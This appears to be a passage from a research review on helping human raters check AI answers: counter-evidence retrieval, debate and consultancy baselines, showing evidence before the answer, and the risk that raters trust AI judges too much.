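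Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for counter-evidence retrieval, because people mostly use models that try to answer correctly and usually do. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any supervision method had beaten open consultancy. The study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its consultant also defended each answer in turn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, in which the consultant never has to defend an answer it considers false, but its judges are language models.

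A method should also be more accurate than accepting every answer, which is possible if people check only the doubtful ones. Jain and colleagues accepted their fact-checking model's verdict when its confidence was high and asked people to judge only the 15% of sentences where its confidence was lowest. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the model alone, 89.3% when unaided people judged those sentences, and 91.3% when they also saw search results and quotes. A counter-evidence search could likewise interrupt the rater only when the model's confidence is low or the opposing evidence is strong.

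### Showing the evidence before the answer

The simplest way to keep the model's answer from biasing how raters read the evidence is to hide the answer until they have made a judgment. For example, a system can search for evidence against the claim that vitamin D prevents fractures without showing raters the claim. It could show them only the question, with supporting and opposing passages in mixed order. This suits paid raters better than ordinary users, who asked the model because they wanted an answer. It may not remove the bias completely, because raters can often guess what the model would say.

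*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a randomized trial of the two orders. One group would see the AI's verdict and explanation straight away, and another would see evidence and record a judgment first. Both would later judge new claims without the AI. The paper's one brief example, from an existing study, left the interface's effect on later unaided judgments uncertain. The main reason to show evidence first is to protect people from the AI's mistakes, so the trial should include wrong answers from the AI.

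To test the effect of order alone, researchers would need to give both groups the same passages, answer and number of chances to revise. Otherwise the group that sees the evidence first may do better only because it had to stop and make an extra judgment.

### Recording a judgment first

Asking raters for a judgment before showing them the model's answer takes little effort, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance on AI advice. The studies by Recchia, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues can't show whether it helps, because every participant recorded a judgment first.

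Having raters record a judgment before they see the model's answer isn't enough to keep them from being swayed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when people had recorded the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, about half gave up the right answer. A first judgment may also be little more than a guess. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary study, first guesses were right only 55% of the time. A rater who commits to a guess may then defend it against good evidence. It would probably work better to ask for the judgment after the rater has read passages on both sides but before the model's answer appears.

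### Having a separate system choose the opposing evidence

GPT-4's research questions suggest that a model may not search in the right places for evidence against its own mistake. A separate retriever or a different model might do better. No study here tested this with people by comparing opposing passages chosen by the answering model with those chosen by another system.

A separate retriever would also give raters something closer to two consultants than to a debate, because retrieved passages don't reply to one another. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a similar baseline, double consultancy, in which a judge reads a separate case for each answer. Comparing this baseline with debate shows how much the replies add. If they add a lot, a panel of opposing passages will help less than the debate results suggest, unless it also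 explains how the passages relate to each other.

Raters could also trust the second system too much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people checked AI-made video advertisements for mistakes in how they showed the product. Two reviewers who couldn't see an AI judge's findings marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average. With the findings on screen, the majority of reviewers marked it wrong in 58% of the same scenes. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% of its findings matched labels people made without seeing the findings. Unaided reviewers may have missed some real mistakes, so the AI was probably right more than 46% of the time. But people may accept an objection as uncritically as an answer, and a rater who sees a passage labeled "evidence against this claim" could reject a true claim.
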